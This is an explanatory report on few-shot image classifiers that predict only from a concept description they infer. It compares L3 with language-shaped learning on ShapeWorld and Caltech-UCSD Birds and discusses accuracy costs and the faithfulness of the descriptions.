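# Few-shot image classifiers that predict only from a concept description they infer

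## What is a language-bottleneck few-shot classifier?

A few-shot image classifier learns a new visual category from a handful of labelled pictures, whereas an ordinary image classifier trains on hundreds or thousands. Those few pictures are called the support set, and the pictures it must then label are called query images. A language-bottleneck few-shot classifier uses the support set to generate a concept description, a sentence or so stating what the pictures have in common. It then labels each query image using that description, without using the support set again. Researchers have built such systems since 2017, at first from small neural networks and now from large pretrained models. They hoped that words would steer a classifier towards the kinds of categories people use, and that anyone could read the description to find out what the classifier had learned.

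A few-shot classifier might be given a support set of four images, each showing a red circle to the left of a blue square among two or three unrelated shapes, and asked whether a fifth image belongs with them. This is difficult because many rules fit the four images, including "a circle is to the left of a square", "there is a red circle", and any number of rules about pixel values that have no name in English. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) make the general point in *Learning with Latent Language* that with only five or ten examples, any family of models rich enough to contain the right rule is also likely to overfit, settling on a rule that is true of the examples but false elsewhere. The classifier therefore needs something besides the support set to narrow the choice.

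A few-shot classifier usually learns from other tasks first. It trains on thousands of small problems of the same form, each with its own support set and query images, and researchers then test it on new problems. An "N-way, K-shot" problem has N categories to choose among and K support images of each. The circle-and-square problem is a special case with one category, four examples and a yes-or-no answer. In the setting this report covers, the training problems come with descriptions but the test problems don't, so the classifier must generate any text it uses at test time.

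### Where the text sits

A language bottleneck has two parts. The proposer takes the support set and generates candidate descriptions, and the interpreter takes one description and one query image and returns a label or a probability. If *S* is the support set, *w* the description and *x* the query image, the proposer computes *w* from *S*, and the prediction is *f*(*x*, *w*), which depends on *S* only through *w*. Two support sets that produce the same description must therefore produce the same label for every query image, apart from random sampling. In the running example, the proposer might generate "a red circle is to the left of a blue square", after which the classifier would no longer need the four images. If it then gets the concept right, it must have relied on the description, because it had no other information from the support set.

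Proposers usually generate more than one candidate. Hypothesis search means generating many candidate rules, testing each on the support set and keeping those that fit. Andreas and colleagues already did this on a small scale, with ten candidates per image problem. Testing uses the support images a second time, but the bottleneck holds because the result only determines which sentence is used for prediction.

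Auxiliary language training uses the same descriptions only to train the image network. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) trained a network that turns each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists of the support images. During training, a second network has to reproduce the description from this average, which pushes the image network to encode the features that the descriptions mention. At test time, they discard the second network and label a query image by its numerical similarity to the average. Because the classifier uses no text at this stage, its decisions cannot be attributed to a description.

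Other systems decide first and explain afterwards. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues gave a sentence generator a bird photograph and the species a classifier had predicted for it. They trained the generator to mention features that are visible in the photograph and help distinguish the species, such as the red eye of a western grebe. They distinguished "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains why the output is compatible with the picture, and chose to produce justifications. Current vision-language models, which accept images and text in one prompt, can also explain an answer after giving it. One protocol in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) makes the model commit to an answer before asking it to explain that answer. Such an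 explanation may happen to be accurate, but the decision came before it and cannot have depended on it.

Having the model explain before it answers does not by itself create a bottleneck. The same work has a protocol that uses this order, but the picture is part of the same conversation. In a few-shot version, the model would still see the four support images while labeling the fifth image, and it could base the label directly on them. A bypass is any path by which the support set affects the prediction without passing through the description. Some classifiers include one deliberately. The classifier in *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions* (Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka, 2022) learns from the images and the generated text together, and it outperformed the paper's baselines.

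A classifier can also bypass its written rule in ways that are easy to miss. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) turn each proposed rule into short computer programs that sort images. When no program sorts at least 90 per cent of the example images correctly, a vision-language model labels the new image instead, with the labelled examples in its prompt. For those problems, the prediction can draw directly on the examples rather than only on the written rule.

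### One text per concept, or one text per image

The phrase "language bottleneck" has a second use in the literature. In the systems above, the text describes a concept. One sentence sums up four images, and the interpreter still receives the fifth image directly. In other systems, the text describes a single image and replaces it. *Reading Is Believing* (Udo and Koshinaka, 2024) runs a captioning model on each photograph and passes only the caption to a text classifier. The paper lists *Learning with Latent Language* as a model that classifies images from language alone, which is misleading because that model's interpreter compares an encoding of the description with an encoding of the query image.

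When a system writes one sentence per concept, the support set can affect the prediction only through that sentence. The interpreter still sees the pixels of the query image, though, so when given "a red circle is to the left of a blue square" it may respond to redness anywhere in the picture. Writing one caption per image keeps those pixels from the classifier, but the training examples can still affect its predictions without passing through a written rule. Udo and Koshinaka tuned their text classifier on 12,724 captioned photographs of disasters, and whatever rule it learned is in its weights, where nobody can read it. A system could impose both restrictions by captioning every image and then finding a written rule about the captions, but it would risk losing information at each step.

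How much information a caption loses depends on the captioner. One model described a photograph of a hurricane at sea as "an oil rig in the middle of the ocean on a foggy day", omitting the waves, and the text classifier labelled it "not disaster". Over seven types of disaster, Udo and Koshinaka measured 42.4 per cent accuracy with a basic captioner, 78.1 per cent with a much stronger one, and 84.2 per cent for their best image classifier. The text-only system reached 85.1 per cent with a tool that appends long strings of matching phrases to a caption. That lead is narrow and comes from one dataset, and the tool writes prompts for image generators, so its output is not meant for human readers.

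Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing in Words*, went further and trained the text generation itself for classification accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their system reached 67.1 per cent accuracy from the words alone, compared with 42.8 per cent for captions from the underlying captioning model. But the text became harder to read. For a photograph of an English springer, a breed of spaniel, the output was "there dog span span bern bern bern bern bern". Text like this may be a private code, with a meaning for the interpreter that it doesn't have for an ordinary reader. A bottleneck forces information through words, but the interpreter can still use those words differently from English speakers. This is as true of concept descriptions as it is of captions.

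### What the description has to live up to

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning. It distinguishes this from plausibility, since a fluent explanation can persuade people and still miss what drove the output. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited pictures to alter the things that models' explanations cited. They found substantial mismatches across 120 examples between the explanations and what the answers depended on.

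Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, but a language bottleneck allows a fairly concrete test of it because an experimenter can edit the description the classifier takes as input. Causal faithfulness means that changing the description changes the predictions in the way its content implies. If an experimenter replaces only "left" with "right" in the running example, the answer should go from yes to no for an image whose only red circle is to the left of its only blue square. If the answer doesn't change, the edit had no effect on that prediction. If answers change on images where left and right make no difference, the word is affecting predictions in a way that its English meaning doesn't explain.

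Experimenters also use an "oracle" condition, in which they replace the inferred description with the true one, supplied by the dataset or a person. Any remaining errors come from the interpreter, because the proposer's description is no longer used.

Human simulatability is a stricter standard that measures how well a person who has the description can predict the classifier's outputs, including its errors. Someone who reads "a red circle is to the left of a blue square" will answer correctly for nearly every image, so they will mispredict the classifier nearly every time it is wrong.

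### Three test beds

*ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) is software that generates pictures of coloured shapes with English captions. It samples a list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions, renders the list as an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and uses a grammar to produce a sentence that is true of the list. For negative cases, it alters the sentence or samples a new list, then checks that the sentence and the list disagree. The original task was to judge whether a caption and an image agree, which is the same task the interpreter performs.

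Andreas and colleagues made this into a few-shot problem by hiding the caption. The classifier is given four images that fit the caption and must decide whether a fifth does. The fifth fits in half of the problems, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Every caption states a spatial relation between two objects, as in the running example. The dataset has 2,643 distinct captions, written with a vocabulary of only 30 words that includes eight colours and eight shapes. There are 9,000 training problems, and half of the test problems use a concept absent from training.

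ShapeWorld is useful because researchers always have the true description of each concept. But every concept fits into a short sentence by construction, so the dataset cannot test how a classifier handles concepts that are hard to put into words. Kuhnle and Copestake reported that the neural models of the time failed on spatial relations in particular. A low score on the few-shot version may therefore come from an interpreter that cannot distinguish left from right, however good the description is.

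Caltech-UCSD Birds contains 11,788 real photographs of birds in 200 categories, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) released as *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*. For *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) later paid online workers to write ten one-sentence descriptions of each photograph, covering only appearance and never naming the species. In the version that Mu and colleagues use, the classifier gets one photograph from each of five species and must decide which of the five a new photograph belongs to, so guessing scores 20 per cent. Training problems draw on 100 species, test problems use another 50, and the remaining 50 are set aside for tuning.

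The sentences fit the concepts less well here than in ShapeWorld, because a worker described one bird in one photograph, while the classifier needs a description that holds for the species. When Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to name the species from a sentence alone, it was right for 22 per cent of unseen sentences. They suggested this may be because many descriptions, such as a white bird with grey wings, fit several species. Picking one of five is easier than naming a species outright, but such descriptions still put a bottleneck classifier at a disadvantage on Birds. Wah and colleagues also warn that their images overlap with ImageNet, so a network's pretraining there may have included some of the test photographs.

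Bongard problems are named after Mikhail Bongard, who published a hundred of them in a 1970 book on pattern recognition. Each has twelve simple black-and-white diagrams, six on the left that share a property and six on the right that all lack it (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024, *Bongard in Wonderland*). Sometimes the diagrams on the right only lack the property (a circle, no circle), but more often they share a contrasting one, as with triangles and quadrangles. The solver must state the rule in words. More than one rule can correctly separate the two sides, so a person or another model has to judge the answers.

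The original puzzles have no query image. Langenfeld and colleagues create queries by holding out one diagram from each side and asking for their labels given the other ten, repeating this until every diagram has been held out. Wüst and colleagues test separately whether a model can solve a problem and whether it can sort the diagrams when given the right rule, since a model may be able to do either without the other. The puzzles' age is a drawback for testing pretrained models, whose training data may include the solutions posted online. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, points to a website where Harry Foundalis has collected the original hundred puzzles and many later imitations.

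Results on these test beds bear on how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy and whether it makes the description faithful. A sentence carries far less information than the images behind it, and a classifier that keeps the images may do better for that reason alone. If a system with no bypass beats guessing on a balanced test, the sentence must have carried some information about the concept, since nothing else could have. But that information may not be what an English reader finds in the sentence. Langenfeld and colleagues warn that a model's stated rule might be to separate spirals from other shapes when in practice the model relies on some incidental cue.

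## How does a classifier learn to use a description it wrote itself?

*Learning with Latent Language*, by Andreas and colleagues, introduces the language-bottleneck classifier L3. In its language-learning phase, the interpreter and the proposer learn from problems that come with true descriptions. In the concept-learning phase, L3 receives a new support set without a description and searches for a sentence that fits it. In the evaluation phase, the interpreter uses that sentence to label query images. The interpreter is never trained on the proposer's sentences, so it has to apply what it learned from true descriptions to a sentence that may be wrong.

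L3 combines ideas from two older ways of learning from a few examples. Program synthesis searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, such as a search-and-replace command that turns each input word into its output. The restricted form of a program excludes many of the odd rules that would also fit. But someone has to write the basic operations by hand, and nobody can write one that recognises a small dog. Multitask learning needs no handwritten operations, because it trains one network on many tasks and adjusts a separate list of numbers to fit each task's examples. But hundreds of adjustable numbers easily overfit four images. L3 keeps the shared network and replaces each task's numbers with a sentence. The sentence serves as the program, and the interpreter that runs it can learn from captions what a small dog looks like.

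### Training the interpreter and the proposer

Andreas and colleagues passed each image through VGG-16, an existing image network, and took the features from its last convolutional layer, where the numbers still record where things are in the picture. Two further layers turn these features into a list of 512 numbers, rep(*x*). A recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, turns the description into another list of 512 numbers, encode(*w*). The interpreter combines the two lists:

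*f*(*x*; *w*) = σ(encode(*w*) · rep(*x*))

The dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), turns that total into a probability that the image fits the description. A total of 2 becomes 0.88, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12.

During this phase, the dataset supplies the true description for each problem, and training adjusts only the network's weights, so that *f* is high for images that fit the description and low for images that don't. An interpreter trained only on matching images could get a perfect score by always answering yes, so it also needs images that don't match. *L3 ShapeWorld generation code* (jayelm, 2021), the public program that builds the problems, gives each training problem a fifth image with a yes-or-no label, and about half of these images don't match. The account that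 posted the program also hosts the code of Mu and colleagues.

The proposer works in the opposite direction, from images to a sentence:

*q*(*w* | *S*) = decode(*w* | average of rep(*x*) over the support set *S*)

The decoder is another recurrent network, and it works like an image captioner that starts from the average of four images. It produces a sentence one word at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the true description. Averaging should help because, in the running example, the red circle and the blue square contribute to all four lists, while the unrelated shapes vary from image to image. Because the decoder assigns probabilities to words, sampling from it repeatedly gives different sentences for the same support set.

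The interpreter is trained only on descriptions from the dataset, so the two networks cannot develop a private code during training. However, this also means that the interpreter is not trained on the kinds of mistakes the proposer makes.

### Searching for a sentence that fits

When a new problem arrives, L3 keeps its weights fixed and looks for the sentence with the lowest total loss on the support set. All four support images are positive examples, so the loss on each is the negative logarithm of the interpreter's probability:

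*w*\* = the sentence *w* that minimises Σ −log *f*(*x*; *w*), summed over the images *x* in *S*

Neural networks usually improve through many small adjustments to their weights, but no small adjustment turns "left" into "right". Program synthesis can speed up its search by exploiting the known structure of its programs, but L3's interpreter is a trained network with no written rules to exploit. Andreas and colleagues therefore narrowed the search by sampling ten sentences from the proposer. They scored each sentence with the interpreter on the four support images and kept the one with the lowest loss. The interpreter then labels the query image using only that sentence.

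Suppose the ten samples for the running example include the three sentences below. The probabilities are invented. The last column gives the product of the four probabilities, and maximising it is the same as minimising the total loss.

| Candidate description | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red circle is to the left of a blue square | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
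| a shape is to the left of a blue square | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| a green cross is above a blue square | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |

The search easily discards the sentence about a green cross but then selects "a shape is to the left of a blue square", even though the true description was available. If the query image shows a yellow triangle to the left of a blue square and no red circle, the interpreter will probably give the selected sentence a high probability, and the classifier will wrongly answer yes.

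### What positive examples cannot rule out

This outcome does not depend much on the invented numbers. Every image with a red circle to the left of a blue square also has a shape to the left of a blue square, so an interpreter with consistent probabilities would rate the broad sentence at least as high as the narrow one on every image. L3's interpreter is a dot product followed by a sigmoid, which doesn't guarantee this consistency, so it may sometimes rate the narrow sentence higher. But the selection rule doesn't penalise a description for being too general.

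A single negative example would change the result. Suppose the support set also contained the yellow triangle to the left of the blue square, with the label "no", and the interpreter gave it a probability of 0.1 under the true description and 0.9 under the broad one. A negative example multiplies the product by 1 − *f*, so the true description's product becomes 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41, and the broad description's falls to 0.73 × 0.1, or about 0.07.

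ShapeWorld support sets contain no negative examples, so the proposer has to keep descriptions from being too general. It learned from true captions, so it should write "a shape" about as often as the phrase appears in those captions for similar images. It can't avoid the phrase altogether, because the grammar settings posted in *L3's ShapeWorld dataset* (jayelm, 2021) allow a caption to omit an object's colour or shape. Andreas and colleagues print "a shape is below a white ellipse" among their true descriptions.

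The proposer can keep a broad sentence from being chosen only by not sampling it. Once the sentence is among the ten samples, its probability under the proposer doesn't affect the selection. A more thorough search could therefore make the classifier worse. Testing all 2,643 captions in the dataset would take little compute, but the broadest ones would then be candidates in every problem. Some Bayesian models of concept learning favour the narrowest rule that fits the examples, a preference known as the size principle, but L3's score has no term for this.

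### How well L3 classifies shapes

Andreas and colleagues compared L3 with three other systems. The multitask system fits a list of numbers θ to each problem and predicts σ(θ · rep(*x*)). The meta-learning system averages rep over the support set and predicts from the dot product of that average with rep(*x*), without any fitting on the new problem. Its formula is L3's with averaged image features in place of the encoded sentence. The joint system adds auxiliary language training to the meta-learning system.

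The table gives the percentage of query images that each system labelled correctly. "Old" concepts also appear in the training problems, though with different images, and "new" ones don't.

| System | Test | Validation, old concepts | Validation, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Multitask | 59 | 64 | 49 |
| Meta-learning | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| Meta-learning with joint description prediction | 64 | 63 | 69 |
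| L3 | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| L3 with the true description | 78 | 77 | 80 |

With 1,000 test problems, a score near 70 per cent has a margin of error of roughly three points, so L3's six-point lead is probably not just luck in the choice of problems. Each validation column covers only about 500 problems, which widens the margin to about four points, so L3's 72 per cent on new concepts is too close to the joint system's 69 per cent to show which is better.

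The multitask system did no better than guessing on new concepts. This may be because it has to fit a new list of numbers to four images that are all labelled "yes", and a list that gives "yes" for every image would fit them perfectly. The same weakness lets L3 select an over-general sentence. L3 did about as well on new concepts as on old ones. Andreas and colleagues conclude that a linguistic bottleneck makes generalisation stronger because a sentence states explicitly how a concept is composed from its parts. The multitask result fits that conclusion. But the plain meta-learning system, which uses no language, also did about equally well on old and new concepts, so the bottleneck isn't needed to avoid a drop in performance on new concepts.

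The joint system is the most informative comparison for judging the bottleneck itself, because it learns from the same descriptions as L3 but doesn't use any at test time. However, Mu and colleagues point out that it used separate networks for support and query images and trained only the support network to predict descriptions, so the query network overfitted. Its score of 64 per cent therefore probably understates what auxiliary language training can do. L3 no longer scored higher when Mu and colleagues re-ran it against their own version of the joint system.

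Giving L3 the true description raised its test accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, so imperfect descriptions accounted for eight points of its error. The other 22 points remained even with the correct description, and most of those errors presumably come from the interpreter.

Some errors may come from the test itself. ShapeWorld's original generator checks that a negative image doesn't match its caption, but jayelm's program skips this check. For a negative query, it picks another caption at random and uses an image that fits that caption. Some of these images will also fit the target concept by accident, especially when the concept is as loose as "a shape is below a white ellipse", and a perfect classifier would lose points for answering yes to them.

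### How much the search contributes

Andreas and colleagues measured how much sampling many descriptions helps in a second, text-based task. The system sees five words with their edited versions and has to edit a sixth word by the same rule. In an example from Andreas's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Language* (2018), "warding" becomes "warying" and "pedaled" becomes "peyaled", while "curved" and "drum" stay the same. The rule replaces any "d" that comes before a vowel with "y". The researchers generated such rules at random and paid online workers to describe them. A worker had to edit a held-out word correctly before writing a description.

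The proposer and interpreter work much as before, except that the interpreter now reads the word and the description and writes out the edited word. On the test problems, L3 produced exactly the right word 76 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the meta-learning system, 59 per cent for the joint system and 50 per cent for the multitask system. Copying the input unchanged would score 18 per cent.

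L3's whole lead over the meta-learning system comes from its search over descriptions. On the validation problems, L3 scored 66 per cent when it used only the proposer's single best description, the same as the meta-learning system. It scored 80 per cent when it could choose from 100 sampled descriptions.

This gain may not carry over to ShapeWorld, because the string-editing examples can rule out descriptions that are too general. "Replace every d with y" would wrongly turn "curved" into "curvey", so it has a high loss on that example. Words that stay the same serve as negative examples, which make an over-general rule less likely to be selected from a larger pool of candidates.

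The string-editing results also show that a human description is not always the best input for the interpreter. L3 scored 75 per cent on the validation problems with the workers' descriptions and 80 per cent with its own. Workers occasionally wrote things like "I have no idea". For one rule, the worker's entire description was "e", while L3 inferred "where e appears, replace it and the following letter with q", which fits the examples.

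Because every rule in this task also has an exact formal version, Andreas and colleagues could test how much accuracy a learned interpreter loses. They trained L3 on regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that a computer can execute. Using the expressions it inferred, L3 scored 76 per cent on the validation problems. The score rose to 90 per cent when they replaced its learned interpreter with software that executes the expressions. So a large share of the errors came from carrying out the rules, as with the true descriptions on ShapeWorld. A version trained on ordinary English, also with a learned interpreter, scored 80 per cent, slightly better than the 76 per cent with regular expressions. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of the English descriptions may have reduced overfitting.

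L3 was also tested on a treasure hunt, in which an agent must discover by trial and error where treasure lies relative to a landmark. L3 sampled 100 instructions, tried each, and kept the one with the highest average reward. With that instruction, it immediately outperformed a multitask agent, and further training improved it again.

### Wrong descriptions and right answers

On ShapeWorld, the descriptions that L3 inferred rarely matched the true ones, although its predictions were often right. Andreas and colleagues give two reasons. First, different sentences can mean the same thing, as in their example of "a square is above a red cross" and "a red cross is below a square". Second, part of a description can be enough to reject a query image. In another example, "a circle is above a yellow circle" and "a cyan circle is to the left of a rectangle" state different rules, but knowing that the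 concept involves a circle was enough to answer no correctly.

These reasons cover only some of the six other ShapeWorld problems that Andreas and colleagues print, which they say they did not cherry-pick. In one, L3's sentence is the true description in reverse order. In another, L3 inferred "a magenta triangle is to the left of a pentagon" when the pentagon also had to be magenta. Positive examples cannot exclude an over-general description like this. In the remaining four, the sentence names at least one wrong object but gets a colour, a shape or a direction right. For the concept "a green pentagon is to the right of a yellow shape", for instance, L3 inferred "a green shape is to the right of a red semicircle". The classifier answered two of these four problems correctly, the number expected from guessing, but four problems are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

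A classifier can score well on this dataset using only part of a description, because the negative images are easy to reject. The program chooses each negative query image to fit a different caption, so the image usually has little in common with the target concept. Suppose the generator gives each object one of the eight colours and one of the eight shapes, evenly and independently. An image with four or five objects would then contain a red circle only about 7 per cent of the time. In the running example, a classifier that checked only for a red circle, ignoring the blue square and the words "to the left of", would accept every positive image and reject about 93 per cent of the negative ones, for an overall accuracy above 95 per cent. This shortcut works less well for vaguer captions, because under the same assumption nearly half of all images contain something red.

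A correct answer on ShapeWorld is therefore weak evidence that the classifier applied the whole description. L3's score of 78 per cent with true descriptions also suggests that its interpreter often failed to detect even the objects named in a caption. The mismatch could also come from a private code, which we could not detect from accuracy scores alone.

L3 can also infer the right description and still give the wrong answer. In one string-editing problem, the worker wrote "replace every o with u n" and L3 inferred "change all o to u n", which is the same rule. The rule turns "regulation" into "regulatiunn", but L3's interpreter produced "regulatinun".

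## What accuracy does the bottleneck cost compared with using language only in training?

L3 outscored the classifiers that Andreas and colleagues compared it with, but its lead could have come from passing every prediction through a sentence or from training its image network on thousands of true descriptions. Mu and colleagues separated these effects with language-shaped learning (LSL), a method that trains a classifier on the same descriptions but uses no text when labeling images. If LSL scores higher than L3, the gap is the accuracy lost by making predictions depend on a sentence.

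### How language-shaped learning works

LSL is a form of auxiliary language training built on a prototype network, a standard few-shot classifier. For each category *n*, it averages the features rep(*x*) of the support images to get a prototype, **c***ₙ*. It then measures the similarity *s* between the query image and every prototype, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

*p*(*n* | *x*) = exp(*s*(**c***ₙ*, rep(*x*))) / Σ*ₘ* exp(*s*(**c***ₘ*, rep(*x*)))

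If a bird photograph has similarities of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the prototypes of five species, the classifier gives the first species a probability of 0.56, the second 0.21 and the others about 0.08 each. ShapeWorld problems have only one category, so the classifier instead applies a sigmoid to the dot product of the prototype and rep(*x*). The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, summed over the query images.

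During training, LSL also has a text decoder *g*, a recurrent network much like L3's proposer. The decoder has to produce the true descriptions *w* of each category from its prototype, and the text loss measures how badly it does:

text loss = −Σ log *g*(*w* | **c̃***ₙ*), summed over the categories and their descriptions

total loss = classification loss + λ × text loss

The prototype **c̃***ₙ* in the text loss averages the category's query images as well as its support images. λ sets the weight of the text loss. Mu and colleagues tried several values on validation problems and chose 20 for ShapeWorld and 3 for Birds. Both losses adjust the same image network.

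After training, Mu and colleagues discard the decoder, which leaves an ordinary prototype classifier.

LSL keeps the part of L3's training in which the image network learns by generating descriptions. L3 compares the query image with an encoded sentence, the prototype **c***ₙ* = encode(*wₙ*), and has to search for that sentence at test time. LSL removes the sentence encoder and the search, which makes it up to 50 times faster at labelling images.

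### The controlled comparison

Mu and colleagues wrote their own version of L3, with the same image network and decoder as LSL, and compared both with a prototype classifier that uses no text. On Birds, they attached 20 descriptions to each of the 100 training species rather than to individual photographs, because descriptions of whole categories are cheaper to collect.

They also repeated the ShapeWorld comparison with two image networks that had no pretraining, a small four-layer network and the larger ResNet-18. Liang and Zhang (2021) list the same scores in *Data-Efficient Language Shaped Few-shot Image Classification*. The table gives the percentage of correct labels with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

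| Classifier | ShapeWorld, pretrained network | ShapeWorld, small network from scratch | ShapeWorld, ResNet-18 from scratch | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.59 ± 1.07 | 50.91 ± 1.10 | 58.73 ± 1.08 | 57.97 ± 0.96 |
| L3 | 66.60 ± 1.18 | 62.28 ± 1.09 | 67.90 ± 1.07 | 53.96 ± 1.06 |
| LSL | 67.29 ± 1.03 | 63.25 ± 1.06 | 68.76 ± 1.02 | 61.24 ± 0.96 |

On ShapeWorld, the bottleneck does not clearly reduce accuracy. With each image network, LSL leads L3 by less than a percentage point and the confidence intervals overlap. But on the validation problems, L3 scored 70 per cent and LSL 69, according to slides by Mu and colleagues.

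On Birds, L3 scored 7.3 points below LSL and 4.0 points below the classifier trained without descriptions. Both gaps are much larger than the intervals, but the intervals reflect only the choice of test problems. Retraining the same networks from different starting weights could move the scores further.

Descriptions helped most where the image network had the weakest starting point. Without them, the small network on ShapeWorld did no better than guessing, so it had learned nothing useful from its yes-or-no labels. Adding descriptions raised its accuracy by 11 points in L3 and 12 points in LSL. The Birds experiments also used a small four-layer network trained from scratch, so network size alone doesn't explain L3's poor results there.

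The re-run scores for L3 and the classifier without language are 3 to 4 points lower than those in *Learning with Latent Language*. Mu and colleagues attribute this to their new implementation, which starts from different random weights, and to their recreated dataset, which has 4,000 test problems instead of 1,000. In an early version of their paper, they also mention that they stopped training at the epoch with the best validation score. The drop affects both systems about equally, as L3 led the classifier without language by 6 points in the original experiment and by 6.0 in the re-run.

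### Why the sentence costs more on Birds

Part of the problem on Birds is a shortage of text. L3 has to learn both to produce and to read bird descriptions from 2,000 sentences written by many different people, whereas ShapeWorld's captions come from a grammar with 30 words. When Mu and colleagues used 60 descriptions per species, about one for each photograph, L3 came close to the accuracy of the classifier without language but still fell short. L3 needed several times as much text as LSL, which gained little beyond 10 descriptions per species.

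More computation didn't close the accuracy gap either. Mu and colleagues saw no significant gains from sampling more than ten descriptions per species or from enlarging the networks that produce and process them.

The way L3 selects sentences may also lower its accuracy. For each species, it keeps the sentence that best fits that species' photograph and ignores the other four photographs in the problem, which could serve as negative examples. It could therefore select "this bird is brown with a short beak" for a sparrow even if the sentence fits two of the other birds equally well. Averaging image features partly avoids this, because the average can keep small differences in shade or proportion that nobody mentioned.

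Extra photographs do not seem to narrow the gap between classifiers with the bottleneck and those without language. Liang and Zhang tested the same kinds of classifier on Birds with four support photographs per species instead of one. The classifier without language scored 73.05 per cent, LSL 73.52 and L3 66.98. The bottleneck classifier, L3, was therefore 6.1 points below the one without language, compared with 4.0 points below with one photograph. This would make sense if an average of four photographs is much better than one photograph, while a sentence about four photographs is only slightly better than a sentence about one. But the one-photograph and four-photograph results come from different research groups, so the increase is only suggestive.

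LSL's advantage shrank to half a point in that experiment, which is well within the intervals. Another table in the same paper lists LSL's score as 73.05, the same score that the main table lists for the classifier without language, so one of the two entries is presumably a mistake. Either way, predicting descriptions seems to help most when there is only one photograph to learn from.

### Does the bottleneck itself help?

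Andreas and colleagues attribute L3's generalisation to the explicit structure of a sentence. Mu and colleagues argue that any benefit of L3 comes mostly from shaping the image features during training, and that a classifier with such features does not need a sentence at test time.

In the 2017 experiments, learning to predict descriptions did not improve the joint system of Andreas and colleagues on the test problems, which seemed to rule out the second view. But that system used a separate network for query images, which never had to predict descriptions. LSL uses a single network for both example and query images, and its decoder's input includes the query images. Auxiliary language training raised LSL's accuracy on ShapeWorld by 6.7 points. The separate networks are a plausible explanation for the difference, although the two experiments also differ in other details of training.

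Mu and colleagues then altered the descriptions to find out what LSL learns from them. They kept only the colour words, removed the colour words, shuffled the words within each description, or shuffled whole descriptions between problems. Neither the colour words nor the remaining words gave the full benefit alone. Shuffling the words within each description lowered accuracy on Birds but made little difference on ShapeWorld, even though every ShapeWorld concept is a spatial relation.

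Accuracy dropped significantly when each ShapeWorld problem was paired with another problem's description, so the gain there must depend on the descriptions matching the images, not merely on giving the network a second task.

That check matters because an extra language component can raise accuracy for reasons other than the language. Armengol-Estapé, Michalski and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limits of Multi-modal Meta-Learning with Auxiliary Task Modulation*, trained a separate network to predict attributes or captions from the images, and used its output to adjust the layers of a prototype classifier. With five photographs per species, accuracy on Birds rose from 88.5 to 90.0 per cent. On mini-ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, it fell from 75.4 to 74.9. When they kept the connecting layers but cut off their input from the language network, accuracy did not change significantly,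 so the improvement had come from the additional layers. LSL can't benefit this way at test time, because by then it has no additional layers.

The comparison between LSL and L3 shows that using language only to shape the image features is enough to match L3 on ShapeWorld, but it doesn't prove that L3's gain comes from the same source. The sentence L3 infers might help in some problems and lose information in others, with the two effects cancelling out. A more direct test would be to take the image network from a trained L3, classify with averaged image features instead of sentences, and see whether accuracy changes.

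The ShapeWorld scores of Mu and colleagues also combine concepts that appear in training with concepts that don't. Andreas and colleagues made their claim specifically about new concepts, so L3 could have an advantage there that the combined score doesn't show. The Birds results are some evidence against this, since every test species is new and L3 did worst. But telling bird species apart depends less on combining familiar parts than recognising "a green pentagon to the right of a yellow shape" does.

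Andreas and colleagues have better evidence for the bottleneck outside image classification. L3 also beat the joint system at string editing, which the LSL experiments don't cover. Its lead there depended on searching through many descriptions, which LSL cannot do because it has no description to vary. The bottleneck may be most useful when the examples make a wrong rule easy to detect. In their slides, Mu and colleagues answer the question of whether a bottleneck has any benefit with "No, at least for the tasks explored here."

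*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) reports that agents learning by trial and error did better when trained to predict explanations than when given the explanations as input. This also favours using language as a training signal, although it does not test a bottleneck, because the agents could still see their surroundings.

### Where L3 loses accuracy

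In the original ShapeWorld experiment, L3 scored 70 per cent with the descriptions it inferred and 78 per cent with the true ones. The true descriptions removed 8 of its 30 points of error and left 22. Guessing gets half the answers right on a yes-or-no test, so it may be fairer to measure from 50 per cent. L3 with true descriptions is then 28 points better than guessing, and inferring the description loses 8 of those points.

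The split shows that a better proposer would not have been enough. It also shows that a sentence can carry plenty of information about a ShapeWorld concept, since L3 with the true description did far better than the classifiers that worked from the four images, which scored at most 64 per cent. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the true description settles questions that four positive examples leave open.

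The 8 points are a net figure, so the true description may have corrected more than 8 per cent of the answers while introducing errors in some that had been right by luck with a wrong description. L3 could also score above 78 per cent with other descriptions. In the string-editing experiment of Andreas and colleagues, L3 did better with its own descriptions than with people's. A search that selects sentences by the interpreter's own scores can find wording that suits the interpreter better than the official wording.

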